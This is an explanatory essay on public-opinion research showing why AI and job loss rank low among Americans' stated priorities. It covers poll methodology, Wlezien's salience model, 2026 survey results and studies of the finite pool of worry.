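# Why AI and job loss rank low among the public's priorities

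## What salience means and how polls measure it

In the study of public opinion, salience is how readily an issue comes to mind and how high a person ranks it against other issues. Political scientists care about it because voters and politicians can attend to only a few problems at once, so the most salient issues are more likely to influence votes and laws. Most people say they worry that artificial intelligence (AI) will take jobs, yet hardly anyone mentions the issue when a pollster asks for the country's most important problem. Researchers offer several competing explanations. Judging between them requires care about what each kind of poll measures and what salience means. Dennison (2019) argued in *A review of public issue salience* that the concept remains underspecified and at times contradictory.

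### Concern, opinion, importance and priority

News reports about polls tend to run four different things together.

Concern is how worried a person says they are about one issue on its own. People can worry more about AI without worrying less about the rent.

An opinion is a view about what is true or what ought to happen. In June 2026, 68% of American adults told The Economist/YouGov (2026) that the government needs to regulate AI. Someone can give that answer sincerely and not think about the subject again for a year. Ryan and Ehlinger (2023) looked for "issue publics", groups of voters who care deeply about a particular topic and have settled views on it, and concluded that they exist but are small. If so, most people with an opinion on AI regulation probably don't belong to an AI issue public.

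Importance is how much an issue matters to a person, for example when judging a candidate. People can call many issues important, and political scientists disagree about how well these ratings predict their votes. *New Measures of Issue Salience* (Niemi and Bartels, 1985) tested survey items from 1979 and 1980 that recorded how important each issue was to each respondent. Theory predicted that voters would give more weight to the issues they rated as important, but the data did not show this. Later work gives the idea more support, and *Who prioritises what?* (Off and Trastulli, 2025) cites several studies in which people's attitudes on an issue predict their vote better when the issue is salient to them.

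Priority means putting one issue ahead of another. It is the only one of the four that requires a comparison, and it is the closest to salience. Polls can find both that a majority worries about AI and that only a tiny minority puts it first, because concern and priority are different things.

### Four ways of asking

The simplest method is the concern question, which asks about one issue at a time. The Economist/YouGov (2025) asked employed Americans how worried they were about losing their job, with "very", "somewhat" and "not very" as the possible answers. Repeated over the years, a question like this can show whether worry is rising, but not how the issue ranks, because respondents have nothing to compare it with. Off and Trastulli, who used a German survey that asks how concerned people are about various issues, acknowledge that "concern" may also mix priority with dislike. A respondent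 who dislikes AI could tick "very concerned" to express that dislike.

Pollsters can instead show people a list and have them rate every issue on it. Pew Research Center (2026) did this in April 2026, when 5,103 American adults rated a series of national issues and could call each one "a very big problem". Ratings show how each person views every issue, including those they would never pick as the most important. But respondents can rate everything highly. Wlezien (2003), in *On the Salience of Political Issues*, complained that a scale running from "very important" to "not important at all" provides almost no basis for telling issues apart. That may be a little harsh, since only five people in Off and Trastulli's data from six Western European countries gave all twelve issues the same priority. However, Off and Trastulli also cite evidence that people hesitate to give an issue low priority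 even when they care little about it, which raises the ratings overall.

Asking people to choose one issue from a list produces a ranking, but only of the issues listed. The American polling firm Echelon Insights asks likely voters to pick the biggest issue facing the country, and then the second biggest. In its *January 2026 Omnibus Topline* (2026), the list had fifteen issues, and AI was not among them. Puck's *April 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026) asked the same question with AI added, and 1% chose it first. The Economist/YouGov list of June 2026 still had no AI option, so a voter afraid of automation would most naturally have picked "Jobs and the economy", and the poll could not distinguish that answer from a complaint about wages.

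Small changes to a list question, such as the number of answers allowed or the adjective used, can matter a good deal. YouGov's *The most important issues facing the country* lets British respondents choose up to three. The Office for National Statistics (2025) allows more than three, and 56% of adults in Britain named climate change and the environment as an important issue, a higher share than a single-choice poll could be expected to find. Quinnipiac University (2026) asked American voters to choose the "most urgent" of ten issues, which puts issues with distant deadlines at a disadvantage.

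The oldest of these methods gives people no list to choose from. George Gallup developed the most important problem question in the 1930s, and Gallup (2026) still uses it: "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" People answer in their own words. Their answers have to come to mind unprompted, so this method captures that half of salience best of the four. But someone must then sort the answers into categories. Gallup's include "Economy in general" and one for unemployment and jobs, and a reply such as "people can't find work because of computers" could reasonably go under several. Open questions also vary. In *2026: The Public's Priorities and Expectations* (2025), AP-NORC asked people to name up to five problems they wanted the government to work on. That wording could miss people who fear AI but see no role for the government.

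Any "most important" question, open-ended or not, also leaves some doubt about whose priorities it measures. Johns (2010), in *Measuring issue salience in British elections*, distinguished a personal reading of the question (what matters most to me) from a contextual one (what seems to top the national agenda). Using data from the 2005 British election, he found that people often cited issues prominent in the campaign without being particularly knowledgeable about them. Some respondents may therefore be repeating what is in the news rather than stating their own priorities.

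### An invented example

In a hypothetical example, a pollster asks 100 voters four questions on the same afternoon. Sixty of the voters worry that AI will take jobs.

| Question | Count for AI and jobs | Where the others went |
|---|---|---|
| Are you worried that AI will take jobs? | 60 | 40 are not worried |
| Is each of these fifteen issues a very big problem? | 35 | 25 of the 60 call it a moderate problem |
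| Which one of these fifteen is the biggest? | 3 | Of the 35, 20 pick prices and 12 pick health care |
| What is the most important problem facing the country? (no list) | 1 | Two of the 3 say "jobs", and the pollster files them under unemployment |

So 60%, 35% and 1% can all be accurate descriptions of the same people, none of whom changed their mind at any point.

The lower figures omit a lot of information because a single choice records only each person's top issue. If all 60 worried voters had ranked AI second, just behind prices, the result would be 0%, the same as if they had all ranked it fifteenth. Off and Trastulli criticize "most important" questions in general for not showing how people regard the issues they don't choose. The 60% figure is no more complete, since 95 of the same 100 voters might be worried about prices.

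The low number does, though, at least partly reflect voters' real priorities. Of the 35 voters who think AI and jobs are a very big problem, 32 put something else first, which would matter to a politician with time for only one bill.

### What YouGov changed in June 2025

According to YouGov's *Most important issues facing the US*, the company's American tracker asked respondents until June 2025 to rate how important each issue was to them, and then to choose the most important from those they had rated equally. Since then, respondents have picked one issue from the full list.

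The Economist/YouGov polls from just before and after the change allow a rough comparison. In The Economist/YouGov (2025) poll of May 30 to June 2, 1,610 adults answered both parts. Climate change and the environment was important to 70% of them and the top issue for 6%, compared with 95% and 13% for jobs and the economy. A week later, without the rating step, climate was again the top issue for 6%, and jobs and the economy for 14%. No issue on the list moved by more than two points, well inside the margin of error. Two samples of this size could not detect a small effect, but dropping the ratings did not substantially change the ranking. The later polls no longer show how many people consider each issue important, so a reader who sees an issue at 6% cannot tell whether the other 94% are indifferent to it or just put another issue first.

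In the earlier poll, each of the fifteen issues was important to at least 70% of respondents. Crime was important to 91% but the top issue for only 2%, and foreign policy was important to 84% but the top issue for almost nobody. Most issues show a wide gap between importance and priority when people can choose only one. Such a gap for AI is therefore weak evidence that AI is unusual, and an explanation of its low rank has to show why people choose other issues first.

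### Wlezien's critique: importance times problem

The political scientist Christopher Wlezien raised a deeper objection to the most important problem question in the 2003 working paper, which he published as a journal article in 2005. Scholars had long treated the answers as a measure of how important issues are. Wlezien pointed out that pollsters ask people to name a *problem*, which has two components.

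One is importance (I), the weight a person gives an issue when judging politicians. The other is problem status (P), the distance between what the person wants and what they are getting. How far an issue counts as an important problem is the product of the two:

important problem = I × P

Wlezien's formula multiplies an issue's importance by its problem status, and the most important problem is the issue with the highest score. He illustrates this with arbitrary values between 0 and 1. An issue with importance 0.9 and problem status 0.1 scores 0.09, while an issue with importance 0.5 and problem status 0.9 scores 0.45 and ranks higher, although the person cares about it much less. People may therefore care a great deal about national security and never mention it in peacetime.

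Mentions of an issue can therefore also fall when nothing about that issue has changed, because something else got worse. Wlezien tested this with Gallup's American data from 1973 to 2000, using an index of leading economic indicators to measure the state of the economy and the public's net dislike of Russia to measure foreign threats. Each one-point worsening in the economic index went with about 1.4 percentage points more mentions of economic problems and about 1.5 points fewer mentions of foreign and all other problems combined.

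Together, the two indicators accounted for 73% of the variation in mentions of the economy, 59% for foreign affairs and 68% for everything else. According to Wlezien, changes in importance could explain at most the remaining variation, and some of that must be survey error.

The I × P formula is a sound way to think about the question, but those percentages are less reliable. They rest on 28 years of data from one country, and dislike of Russia is a crude measure of danger abroad. The method also assumes that importance does not change with events. If a recession makes people care more about the economy, as well as making the economy worse, the calculation attributes the whole effect to problem status. Importance could then explain more than Wlezien's maximum estimate.

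Asking about the most important "issue" instead of the most important "problem" does not fix the question. Jennings and Wlezien (2011), in *Distinguishing between most important problems and issues?*, found that British answers to the two versions were strikingly similar, and that both mostly reflected how badly things were going.

### Slow-moving issues

A slow-moving issue is a problem whose harm builds up over years, with no single date or event to mark it. Climate change and public debt are the standard examples. People often put AI job loss in the same class because they expect the losses to be gradual, as one employer leaves vacancies unfilled, another hires fewer graduates, and a third lets a department shrink as staff retire. In any given case, the cause might equally be a weak economy or a bad manager. The label refers to the harm, because the technology can improve very fast while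 its effects on employment spread slowly. The label is also a forecast, and it would no longer fit after a year of mass layoffs that employers openly blamed on AI.

Wlezien's formula suggests why such issues do badly in these polls. Their importance may be high, but much of the harm lies ahead, so their problem status today is low. If a parent cares a great deal about whether their children will find work (0.9) but sees little damage so far (0.1), the issue scores 0.09, far below a moderately important issue that is going badly now. Gallup's wording reinforces this, because Gallup asks about the problem facing the country "today". A voter who expects AI to destroy millions of jobs in the 2030s can still correctly answer that today's biggest problem is the price of groceries.

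## Where AI and job loss rank in 2026

In September 2026, 1% of Americans told Gallup that the advancement of computers and technology was the country's most important problem, and another 1% named unemployment and jobs. Gallup's *Most Important Problem*, a page of monthly results, also lists the environment and climate change at 1%, the federal debt at 2%, the cost of living at 13%, and the government or poor leadership at 30%. The table has no category for AI alone, so the technology figure may include people who were thinking of smartphones or social media. Even if every answer in the technology and unemployment categories was about AI taking jobs, the total would be only about 2%.

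Gallup's numbers also make it unlikely that many people consider AI a close second. The September answers add up to 133% because people can name more than one problem, but hardly anyone used an extra answer on technology. Many respondents gave only one answer, so asking everybody for a second choice is a better test. Some American pollsters do this, and very few people choose AI even then.

### The rankings by type of question

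*As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center* (Daniller, Cerda and colleagues, 2026) reports on a July poll in which Pew asked registered voters an open question: which one issue did they most want to hear their local candidates for Congress talk about? Unlike Gallup's wording, this leaves room for problems that haven't happened yet. The published results include every answer that reached 4%, and AI was not among them.

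Few likely voters choose AI as a top issue even when they see it on a list. In Puck's *July 2026 Omnibus Topline* (2026), 1,004 likely voters saw sixteen issues in random order, including AI. Of these, 2% chose AI as the biggest issue facing the country and another 2% chose it as the second biggest. In Navigator Research's *Congressional Battleground Issues Survey* (2026), likely voters in competitive districts chose from a list of 23 issues that Congress should make a top priority. AI was the first choice of 1% and the second choice of another 1%.

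Reminding people of AI by putting it on a list therefore made almost no difference to how many chose it. The reminder may have made more difference for the federal debt, which 2% of Gallup's respondents named unprompted and 7% of Navigator's chose from the list. The two polls asked different people different questions, and I × P would predict some difference between them anyway, but the comparison at least shows that a slow-moving issue can do better on a list than in an open question. Forgetfulness therefore can't be the main reason AI ranks low.

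AI gets a much larger share when people don't have to choose between issues. In an AP-NORC poll of 1,119 adults on October 8–12, 35% counted AI among the most important issues in their vote and 85% counted the economy, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). Similarly, 84% of registered voters in a separate Pew poll that autumn called the economy very important to their vote, according to Hartig's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026).

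In the AP-NORC poll, about 4 in 10 registered voters also said new laws regulating AI should be a high priority for the next Congress (Sanders and Catalini, 2026, *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran*). About as many wanted Congress to investigate the Trump administration, and only about half as many wanted it to support the president's agenda. By this measure, AI regulation is a mainstream demand, but about 8 in 10 voters would rank it no higher than lowering the cost of living.

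| Type of question | Poll | Who answered | What they had to name or choose | AI | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open, several answers possible | Gallup, September 2026 | US adults | The most important problem facing the country today | 1% (all technology) | Government 30%, cost of living 13%, federal debt 2%, unemployment 1%, climate and environment 1% |
| Open, one answer | Daniller and colleagues, July 6–12, 2026 | 2,779 US registered voters | The issue they most want candidates to talk about | Under 4% | Economy 29% (including cost of living 15%), government ethics and reform 9%, immigration 7% |
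| One choice from 16 | Puck, July 9–13, 2026 | 1,004 US likely voters | The biggest issue facing the country | 2% (4% with second choices) | Cost of living 29%, political corruption 17%, jobs and the economy 9%, climate and environment 2% |
| One choice from 23 | Navigator Research, May 5–14, 2026 | 1,500 likely voters in competitive US districts | The issue Congress should make a top priority | 1% (2% with second choices) | Cost of living 16%, government corruption 15%, spending and debt 7%, climate and environment 2% |
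| List, several answers | AP-NORC in EconoTimes, October 8–12, 2026 | 1,119 US adults | The most important issues in their vote | 35% | Economy 85%, cost of living 84%, health care 69%, Iran war 64% |
| List, each item rated | AP-NORC in Sanders and Catalini, October 8–12, 2026 | US registered voters | High priorities for the next Congress | About 40% (new AI laws) | Lower living costs about 80%, end the Iran war about 70%, cut the deficit about 50% |

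An issue can rank mid-list with only 1% or 2% of first choices, because a few issues take most of them. In Puck's July poll, five of the sixteen issues (the cost of living, political corruption, the state of democracy, immigration, and jobs and the economy) took about three quarters of the first choices. AI tied with climate change for ninth place, ahead of education, race relations, gun rights, taxes, abortion and drug abuse, which got 1% each. Navigator's respondents put AI level with education, abortion, taxes and housing.

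Almost no voters put AI first when they can pick only one issue, but the same is true of most issues in American politics. Abortion, taxes and education do no better than AI on this question, even though American candidates have campaigned on them for decades. The Puck poll has a margin of error of 3.6 points, so the exact order of the issues is unreliable.

### Compared with climate change, debt and pensions

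Climate change is the issue that ranks closest to AI. The two had equal first-choice shares in Puck's July poll, and climate led 6% to 4% when second choices were included. In Navigator's poll, climate had 3% and AI had 2%, also including second choices. These differences are too small for either poll alone to show which issue ranks higher.

The federal debt ranks higher than AI in both polls. With second choices included, 17% of Navigator's respondents picked government spending and debt, more than eight times the share for AI and more than the 14% for jobs and the economy. In the AP-NORC poll, more voters wanted Congress to reduce the deficit than to regulate AI, but the gap was only about ten points. The Navigator result shows that a slow-moving issue can compete with jobs for voters' attention.

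Even so, the order among the slow-moving issues depends on the poll. Research!America's 2026 survey, *In your opinion, which of the following are the most serious issues*, let people choose three issues. Climate change got 14.5% and the federal deficit 7.3%, the reverse of Navigator's order. One possible reason is that Navigator asked about priorities for Congress, which sets the budget, while Research!America asked which issues were most serious. Navigator's sample also came only from competitive districts. In both polls, the slow-moving issues ranked well below the economy or prices. In Research!America's, the economy got 45% and inflation 38.6%.

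Pensions are harder to place, because pollsters rarely ask about them separately. Navigator's list combined Social Security, the US public pension, with Medicare and Medicaid, the public health insurance programs for older people and people on low incomes. Five percent chose this combination first, and 10% chose it first or second. Some of them were surely thinking of current cuts to health coverage rather than a possible shortfall in the pension fund in the 2030s. People rarely mention pensions when they answer in their own words. In every month from March to September 2026, Gallup recorded either no mentions of Social Security or a share below half a percent, which was lower than the share for technology. Most Americans expect to depend on Social Security at some point, so this suggests that a large personal stake is not enough to bring a slow-moving issue to mind.

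National averages also hide differences in how groups rank an issue. When AP-NORC let people name up to five government priorities in December 2025, 22% of Democrats mentioned the environment, compared with 5% of Republicans. An issue that fewer than 10% of people name nationally can therefore matter a lot to one party's supporters, which gives that party's politicians a reason to keep talking about it.

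### What people say about AI on its own

The results are very different when pollsters ask about concern rather than priorities. In a survey of about 52,000 Americans by Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, 64% worried about job loss. Other pollsters have asked what people expect to happen. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026) reported that 7 in 10 Americans thought AI would cut jobs, with Gen Z the most pessimistic. When Bentley University and Gallup asked about the next decade, nearly 8 in 10 expected AI to reduce the number of US jobs and 6% expected it to increase them, according to Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*.

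People also worry about AI for reasons other than work. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) describes a September 18–21 poll in which 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. That would be roughly 4 in 10 people overall if the three groups were about equal in size. EconoTimes reports that 91% of adults in another September poll, by Quinnipiac, considered AI guardrails important.

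In Puck's July poll, the same 1,004 voters answered questions about AI's effects and about the country's biggest issue. Asked whether AI would on balance be more helpful or more harmful for humanity, 39% (about 390 people) chose harmful and 38% chose helpful, while about 20 people called AI the country's biggest issue. Because the same people answered both questions, the gap in this poll can't be explained by an unusually worried sample or a shift in opinion between polls.

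Health care has a gap of similar size between the share of people who worry about it and the share who name it as the most important problem. In March 2026, 61% of Americans worried "a great deal" about the availability and cost of health care, the highest share for any of the 16 domestic issues in Gallup's *Healthcare Reclaims Top Spot Among U.S. Domestic Worries*, but only 3% named it as the most important problem that month. In April, 73% of adults called the affordability of health care a very big problem in Pew Research Center's *How views of the problems facing the nation have shifted over time* (2026), while 3% of Gallup's respondents named health care as the most important problem. About half of Americans worried a great deal about federal spending and the deficit in March, and 1% named the debt as the most important problem.

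Health care shows a gap this wide too, even though people pay health care bills every month, so such gaps are not limited to future threats. AI is more unusual in how few additional people pick it when they choose from a list. In Puck's July poll, 13% chose health care first or second, about three times as many as chose AI.

### Other countries

AI appears more important to the public in the largest international comparison than in the American polls. The British research firm Public First polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, including Canada, Germany, Japan, Nigeria, Indonesia and Brazil. GZERO Media (2026) reported in June that just over a third ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, putting it ahead of immigration, energy security and geopolitical rivalries. The fears people described most often were job losses, humans losing control of advanced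 AI, and misuse by bad actors, so the figure doesn't measure concern about jobs alone.

In the US polls, by contrast, immigration ranks well above AI. In July, 10% of Puck's respondents called immigration the biggest issue and 2% chose AI. The two surveys differ at least in their countries, the number of issues a person could pick, and the period the question covered. Letting people name several concerns could by itself explain the other survey's level, since AP-NORC's list question produced almost the same share, 35%, from Americans alone. But it does not explain why AI came out ahead of immigration.

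The five-year horizon might explain why AI ranks higher relative to immigration. In Wlezien's terms, asking about the next five years brings in harm that people expect but haven't yet seen, which should help AI more than an issue people already argue about. However, the mix of countries could produce the same result if immigration is a smaller issue in Vietnam or Nigeria than in the United States. To separate the two explanations, a pollster would have to test both wordings in the same country.

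Public First also asked whether AI would make society better or worse, and the answers differed widely between countries. The United States and Canada had the highest net share of negative answers, followed by France, the United Kingdom and Germany. Nigerians were the most positive, ahead of people in Vietnam, India and Brazil. People can be pessimistic about AI without making it a priority. Americans were among the most pessimistic in the survey, but they hardly ever name AI as the top problem at home.

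Between March and October 2025, Gallup asked about 1,000 people aged 15 and over in each of 107 countries an open question about the most important national problem. The economy came first, with a median of 23% across countries, and work, including unemployment, came second at 10%, according to Semafor's *Economic worries top list of world's concerns, report finds* (2026). Axios' *The economy is the world's most important problem, but not America's* (2026) reports that Americans most often named politics instead, as did people in only eight other countries.

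In Gallup's monthly American polls, between 1% and 3% of respondents named unemployment throughout the first nine months of 2026, much lower than the global median. In countries where work is the second most common answer, the people who give it could include many who are afraid of losing a job to a machine. We can therefore learn little from an American ranking about how job loss, as opposed to AI, ranks in the rest of the world.

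### Is AI rising?

AI has risen slightly, if at all, in answers to the open-ended question. Gallup's *Most Important Problem* (2024) gives seven readings up to April 2024. The technology category had no mentions in the first two, less than half a percent in the next three, and 1% in the last two. The 2026 readings were similar, with less than half a percent in March, May, June and July, and 1% in April, August and September. Because of rounding, the latest rise could be as small as from 0.4% to 0.6%.

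Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus didn't expect a much higher share. Their latest estimate for the category's share by the end of 2025 was 1.15%, on the question *What percentage of Americans will identify computers/technology advancement*.

The share of people naming unemployment shows no upward trend either. Gallup (2026) put it at 2% in January and February and 3% in March. It was back at 3% in June and down to 1% in September. If many people had begun to fear AI's effect on their work and described that as a jobs problem, this share should have grown.

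The share of Americans naming technology has moved by only about one percentage point since 2023, even though answers to the question can change quickly. The share naming any economic problem ranged from 12% to 20% in 2018, then reached 46% in October 2022, when inflation was high. It rose from 28% to 38% between July and August 2026.

Pollsters have only recently begun to include AI in polls that ask people to choose from a list. It was missing from Echelon Insights' *October 2025 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2025) and from the firm's January 2026 list. By April 2026 it was an option in the version Puck published, and it remained one in Puck's *May 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026) and Echelon Insights' *June 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026). The shares below combine first and second choices.

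| Biggest or second biggest issue | Oct 2025 | Apr 2026 | May 2026 | Jun 2026 | Jul 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | Not on the list | 3% | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| Environment and climate change | 4% | 6% | 4% | 6% | 6% |
| Jobs and the economy | 22% | 23% | 23% | 23% | 22% |
| Cost of living | 44% | 46% | 52% | 46% | 45% |

The share of voters choosing AI is flat, since a one-point rise is well within the margin of error. The share choosing "Jobs and the economy" did not fall when AI became an option. If many voters worried about automation had been choosing jobs for lack of a better option, some of them should have switched to AI.

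Navigator's polling shows the same pattern. When the firm added seven issues to its list in May 2026, including AI, the share of voters who chose jobs first went from 6% to 7%. "Threats to democracy" fell from 23% to 12% in the same poll, which was the first to offer "Integrity of elections" (5%) and "Reining in government overreach" (6%). Those three shares add up to 23%, though the match may be partly luck because Navigator also changed its set of districts. Still, voters seem to switch to a new option when it fits their worry better, and very few switched from jobs to AI.

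AI has not risen in Navigator's polls even though older slow-moving issues have lost ground. Government spending and debt was the first choice of 16% of respondents in February 2025 and 7% in May 2026. Part of the drop came when Navigator added government corruption to the list in May 2025, but debt then fell from 13% to 9% in the next poll, which offered the same issues. Climate change fell from 9% to 3% over the whole period, counting first and second choices.

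Stated concern has changed much more. In the Bentley University surveys described by Gallup (2026), 40% of Americans believed in 2023 that AI did more harm than good. The share fell to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026, about where it had been in 2023. Among adults under 30, it is now nearly half.

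## The view that urgent problems push slower ones aside

The simplest explanation for AI's low rank is that people have more pressing problems. They have to pay for groceries and hospital bills now, whereas most of the job losses they expect from AI are still years away. Someone who can press a politician on only one or two issues has good reason to start with those already doing harm, especially if there seems to be time to return to AI later. On this view, people can sensibly worry about AI and still name something else as their priority. In 2026, Americans' more urgent concerns included prices, health costs and a war with Iran.

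Countries in extreme situations provide the best evidence for this view. In the 107-country survey reported in Gallup's *The World's Most Important Problem* (2026), 83% of Ukrainians and 71% of Israelis named safety and security as their country's most important problem. No other problem reached 10% in either country.

Poverty seems to have a similar but milder effect. In low-income countries, a median of 38% named the economy or the cost of food and shelter, compared with 21% in high-income countries. Jobs can also be the urgent problem. In Finland, where unemployment reached 10.3% in October 2025, 17% of people named work, compared with a median of 4% across high-income countries.

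People in richer countries do not necessarily turn to slow-moving issues, though. They name the economy less often but politics and government more often, with a median of 14% naming the latter in high-income countries and 5% in low-income ones. The environment and climate change had a median of only 3% worldwide. None of Gallup's twelve categories covers technology, so the survey can't show whether people in richer countries name AI more often.

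Economic growth may not free up much attention either. Across countries, the share of people naming economic problems was almost unrelated to recent GDP growth (a correlation of 0.11). That share was lower where more people said they lived comfortably on their household income (−0.43). If AI makes an economy grow faster but many households still struggle with their bills, those households will probably keep naming the economy.

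At least two mechanisms could explain all of this. Individuals may have a limited capacity for worry, or a society may be able to pay attention to only a limited number of issues at once.

### Limited worry

The finite pool of worry is the hypothesis that worrying more about one thing leaves people worrying less about others. The Association for Psychological Science credits the term to the psychologists Patricia Linville and Gregory Fischer, who wrote about it in 1991. The psychologist Elke Weber (2006) applied the idea to climate change and warned that frightening people about it could make them less concerned about other risks.

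Weber's main evidence was an experiment that Hansen and colleagues ran with farmers in Argentina. The farmers made the same planting decisions in two scenarios, the second of which added a seasonal forecast of bad weather. In each, they rated from 0 to 10 how much they worried about politics, the weather and climate, the price of supplies, and the price of their crops. With the forecast, worry about the climate went up, as expected, and worry about politics went down, although nothing political had changed. Within each scenario, the farmers who worried more about politics tended to worry less about the climate (correlations of −0.50 and −0.47).

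The rating scale did not force this result, because a farmer could have given all four worries a 10. But the experiment is fairly weak evidence for a general law. Weber mentions a fall in worry about politics but doesn't mention one in worry about prices. The correlations across farmers may also reflect differences between farms, since someone with irrigated land might reasonably fear taxes more than drought. The forecast may simply have drawn the farmers' attention to the weather while they filled in the form, without using up any emotional capacity.

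Weber also suggested that Americans became less concerned about the environment and civil liberties after the September 11, 2001, attacks because they had become more concerned about terrorism. In Discover's *Understanding the Climate State of Mind*, Weber explained this drop by saying that "we only have so much attention and worry to go around". Weber treated attention and worry as one resource there, but later studies measured them separately and got different results for each.

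### Limited room on the public agenda

Communication researchers reached a similar idea. Zhu (1992), in *Issue Competition and Attention Distraction*, argued that public attention is a zero-sum game, in which one issue can gain only if others lose. An American network's evening newscast had room for only 12 to 15 stories in about 22 minutes. Politicians have limited time and budgets, and ordinary people have limited time and can keep only so much in mind. When surveys let people name as many important issues as they liked, respondents named no more than four or five on average.

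Zhu expressed the competition as an equation. With AI as the issue and everything else combined into a single rival, it becomes:

change in A = (b × M × R) − (c × N × A)

A is the share of people naming AI, and R is the share naming something else. M is the amount of news coverage of AI, and N is the amount covering everything else. The constants b and c describe how effective each kind of coverage is. The first term represents people who switch from other issues to AI because of AI coverage, and the second represents people who switch from AI to other issues because of other coverage.

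If each person names one problem and both kinds of coverage are equally effective, the share naming AI (A) settles at M ÷ (M + N), where M is the amount of AI coverage and N is the amount of other coverage. If the media run 49 other stories for every story on AI, the share settles at 2%. If a war raises the 49 to 99, the share falls to 1%, even though AI coverage has not changed and nobody has become less worried about AI.

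Zhu tested the model on three American issues between June 1990 and April 1991: the budget deficit, the Persian Gulf conflict and the recession. The data came from 16 national polls, the front page of *The New York Times* and the evening news on three networks. In some pairs of issues, each took attention from the other, and in other pairs only one did. A study of three issues, one of them a war, over ten months can't establish a general rule. *Competition, Cooperation, and Coexistence* (Peng and Zhu, 2022) still described it as unsettled whether issues on the public agenda mainly compete or mainly help one another.

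Tests like Zhu's measure attention with the "most important problem" question, and most people give only one answer. Some of the competition these tests find between issues must therefore come from the question itself.

### Why a single answer makes issues compete

When everyone gives exactly one answer, the shares add up to 100%. If the cost of living gains 15 points, the other answers must lose a total of 15 points, even if people are no less worried about those problems. Average worry, by contrast, can rise for every problem at once.

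In an invented example, a hundred people rate their worry about three issues from 0 to 10, and then fuel prices jump. Everyone's worry about prices rises by three points, and their worry about AI taking jobs rises by one, because losing a job would now hurt more.

| People | Worry before (AI, prices, war) | Top issue before | Worry after (AI, prices, war) | Top issue after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
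| 20 | 7, 6, 2 | AI | 8, 9, 2 | Prices |
| 50 | 5, 7, 3 | Prices | 6, 10, 3 | Prices |
| 30 | 4, 5, 6 | War | 5, 8, 6 | Prices |

Average worry about AI rises from 5.1 to 6.1, but the share of people who rank AI first falls from 20% to zero. Anyone who saw only the second figure would wrongly conclude that the public had stopped caring about AI.

The fall disappears if the pollster asks for each person's top two issues. AI is then on 70 of the 100 lists both before and after the price rise.

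In American polls, AI's share stays very small even when second choices count. Most Americans therefore either rank several issues above AI or don't think of it at all. Allowing only one answer lowers AI's score, but removing that limit would not make AI a leading issue.

### Climate change and the 2008 recession

Polls that measure worry about each issue separately better test the idea of a finite pool of worry, and climate change has by far the most data. Like AI job loss, it is a slow-moving issue that has competed with sudden crises for attention.

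The recession that began in 2008 seemed to reduce concern about climate change in both the United Kingdom and the United States. *Beyond the finite pool of worry* (Błaszczyk and Dyczek, 2025) reviews the research and lists two studies that found some support for the displacement hypothesis, one by Whitmarsh in the United Kingdom and one by Scruggs and Benegal (2012) in the United States. In Whitmarsh's study, people came to doubt that climate change was real or serious, which is a much larger change than ranking it lower among their priorities.

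A fall in the national average could have had many causes, such as the fight in Congress over a climate bill in 2009, but a national event like that is less likely to explain differences between places. *The impact of unemployment and economic risk perceptions* (Benegal, 2018) found that Americans were more likely to deny human-caused climate change when local unemployment had risen or when they felt at economic risk themselves. This was true of both Democrats and Republicans, although party and ideology were also strongly linked to denial.

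So hard times probably did weaken public concern about the climate, but it is less clear that this happened because people have a finite pool of worry. Policies to cut emissions can seem likely to threaten jobs and raise energy bills, which gives people who fear unemployment a motive to decide that climate change is exaggerated. Their concern could fall for that reason even if their capacity for worry were not limited.

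The distinction matters for AI because people who fear for their jobs have no obvious reason to deny that AI threatens jobs. A recession might well make them more worried about that threat.

### The pandemic

COVID-19 gave researchers a cleaner test because it arrived suddenly, affected almost everyone, and had little to do with the climate. If people can only worry so much, the pandemic should have taken up much of that worry in the spring of 2020, leaving less for climate change.

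Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, surveyed the same 1,858 UK residents in April 2019 and again in June 2020, after three months of lockdown. Answers to three of the four questions about how serious climate change was did not change significantly. On the fourth, about the danger to "you and your family", the average fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale, a very small effect. Respondents also became slightly more convinced that climate change was real and that humans were causing it.

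When the same people compared the two threats, 43% thought COVID-19 was the bigger threat to the future of the United Kingdom and 42% chose climate change. For the world, 55% chose climate change and 33% chose COVID-19.

Public discussion changed much more. Among UK tweets that carried a location, the share containing the word "climate" fell by more than half, from 0.145% between March 2019 and February 2020 to 0.064% between March and August 2020. Google searches on environmental issues had dropped to new lows by that summer, according to University of Colorado Boulder's *Waning attention to climate change amid pandemic could have lasting effects* (2020).

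The British survey has some weaknesses. A third of the original respondents dropped out before the second round. The period also included the youth climate strikes and the Australian wildfires, which might have raised concern and hidden a fall due to the pandemic. Evensen and colleagues thought this was unlikely to explain the whole result, partly because changes in people's views did not correlate significantly with whether they had heard about these events. The survey also measured how serious people thought the problem was, which is not quite the same as how anxious it made them.

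In *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (2023), Sisco, Constantino and colleagues measured worry and attention separately in the United States, Italy and China. As people worried more about COVID-19 and paid more attention to it, they paid less attention to climate change but did not worry about it any less. The researchers, including Weber, who had made the finite pool of worry well known, concluded that there may be a finite pool of attention but that the evidence for a finite pool of worry is limited.

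*A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2020), an earlier conference poster from the same project, draws on about 20,000 survey responses, 17.6 million tweets and 82,000 news articles from December 2019 to August 2020. About 15,000 of the responses came from surveys that followed the same people over time, so the team could compare each person's answers with their earlier ones. When a person's worry about COVID-19 rose, their worry about climate change tended to rise too.

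The poster also shows that, on Twitter and in the news, more attention to COVID-19 went with less attention to climate change and terrorism but more attention to the economy and unemployment. The pandemic was destroying jobs, so these subjects were linked. An urgent problem can apparently increase attention to related issues. AI job loss might therefore get more attention because of a weak labor market, though not because of a distant war.

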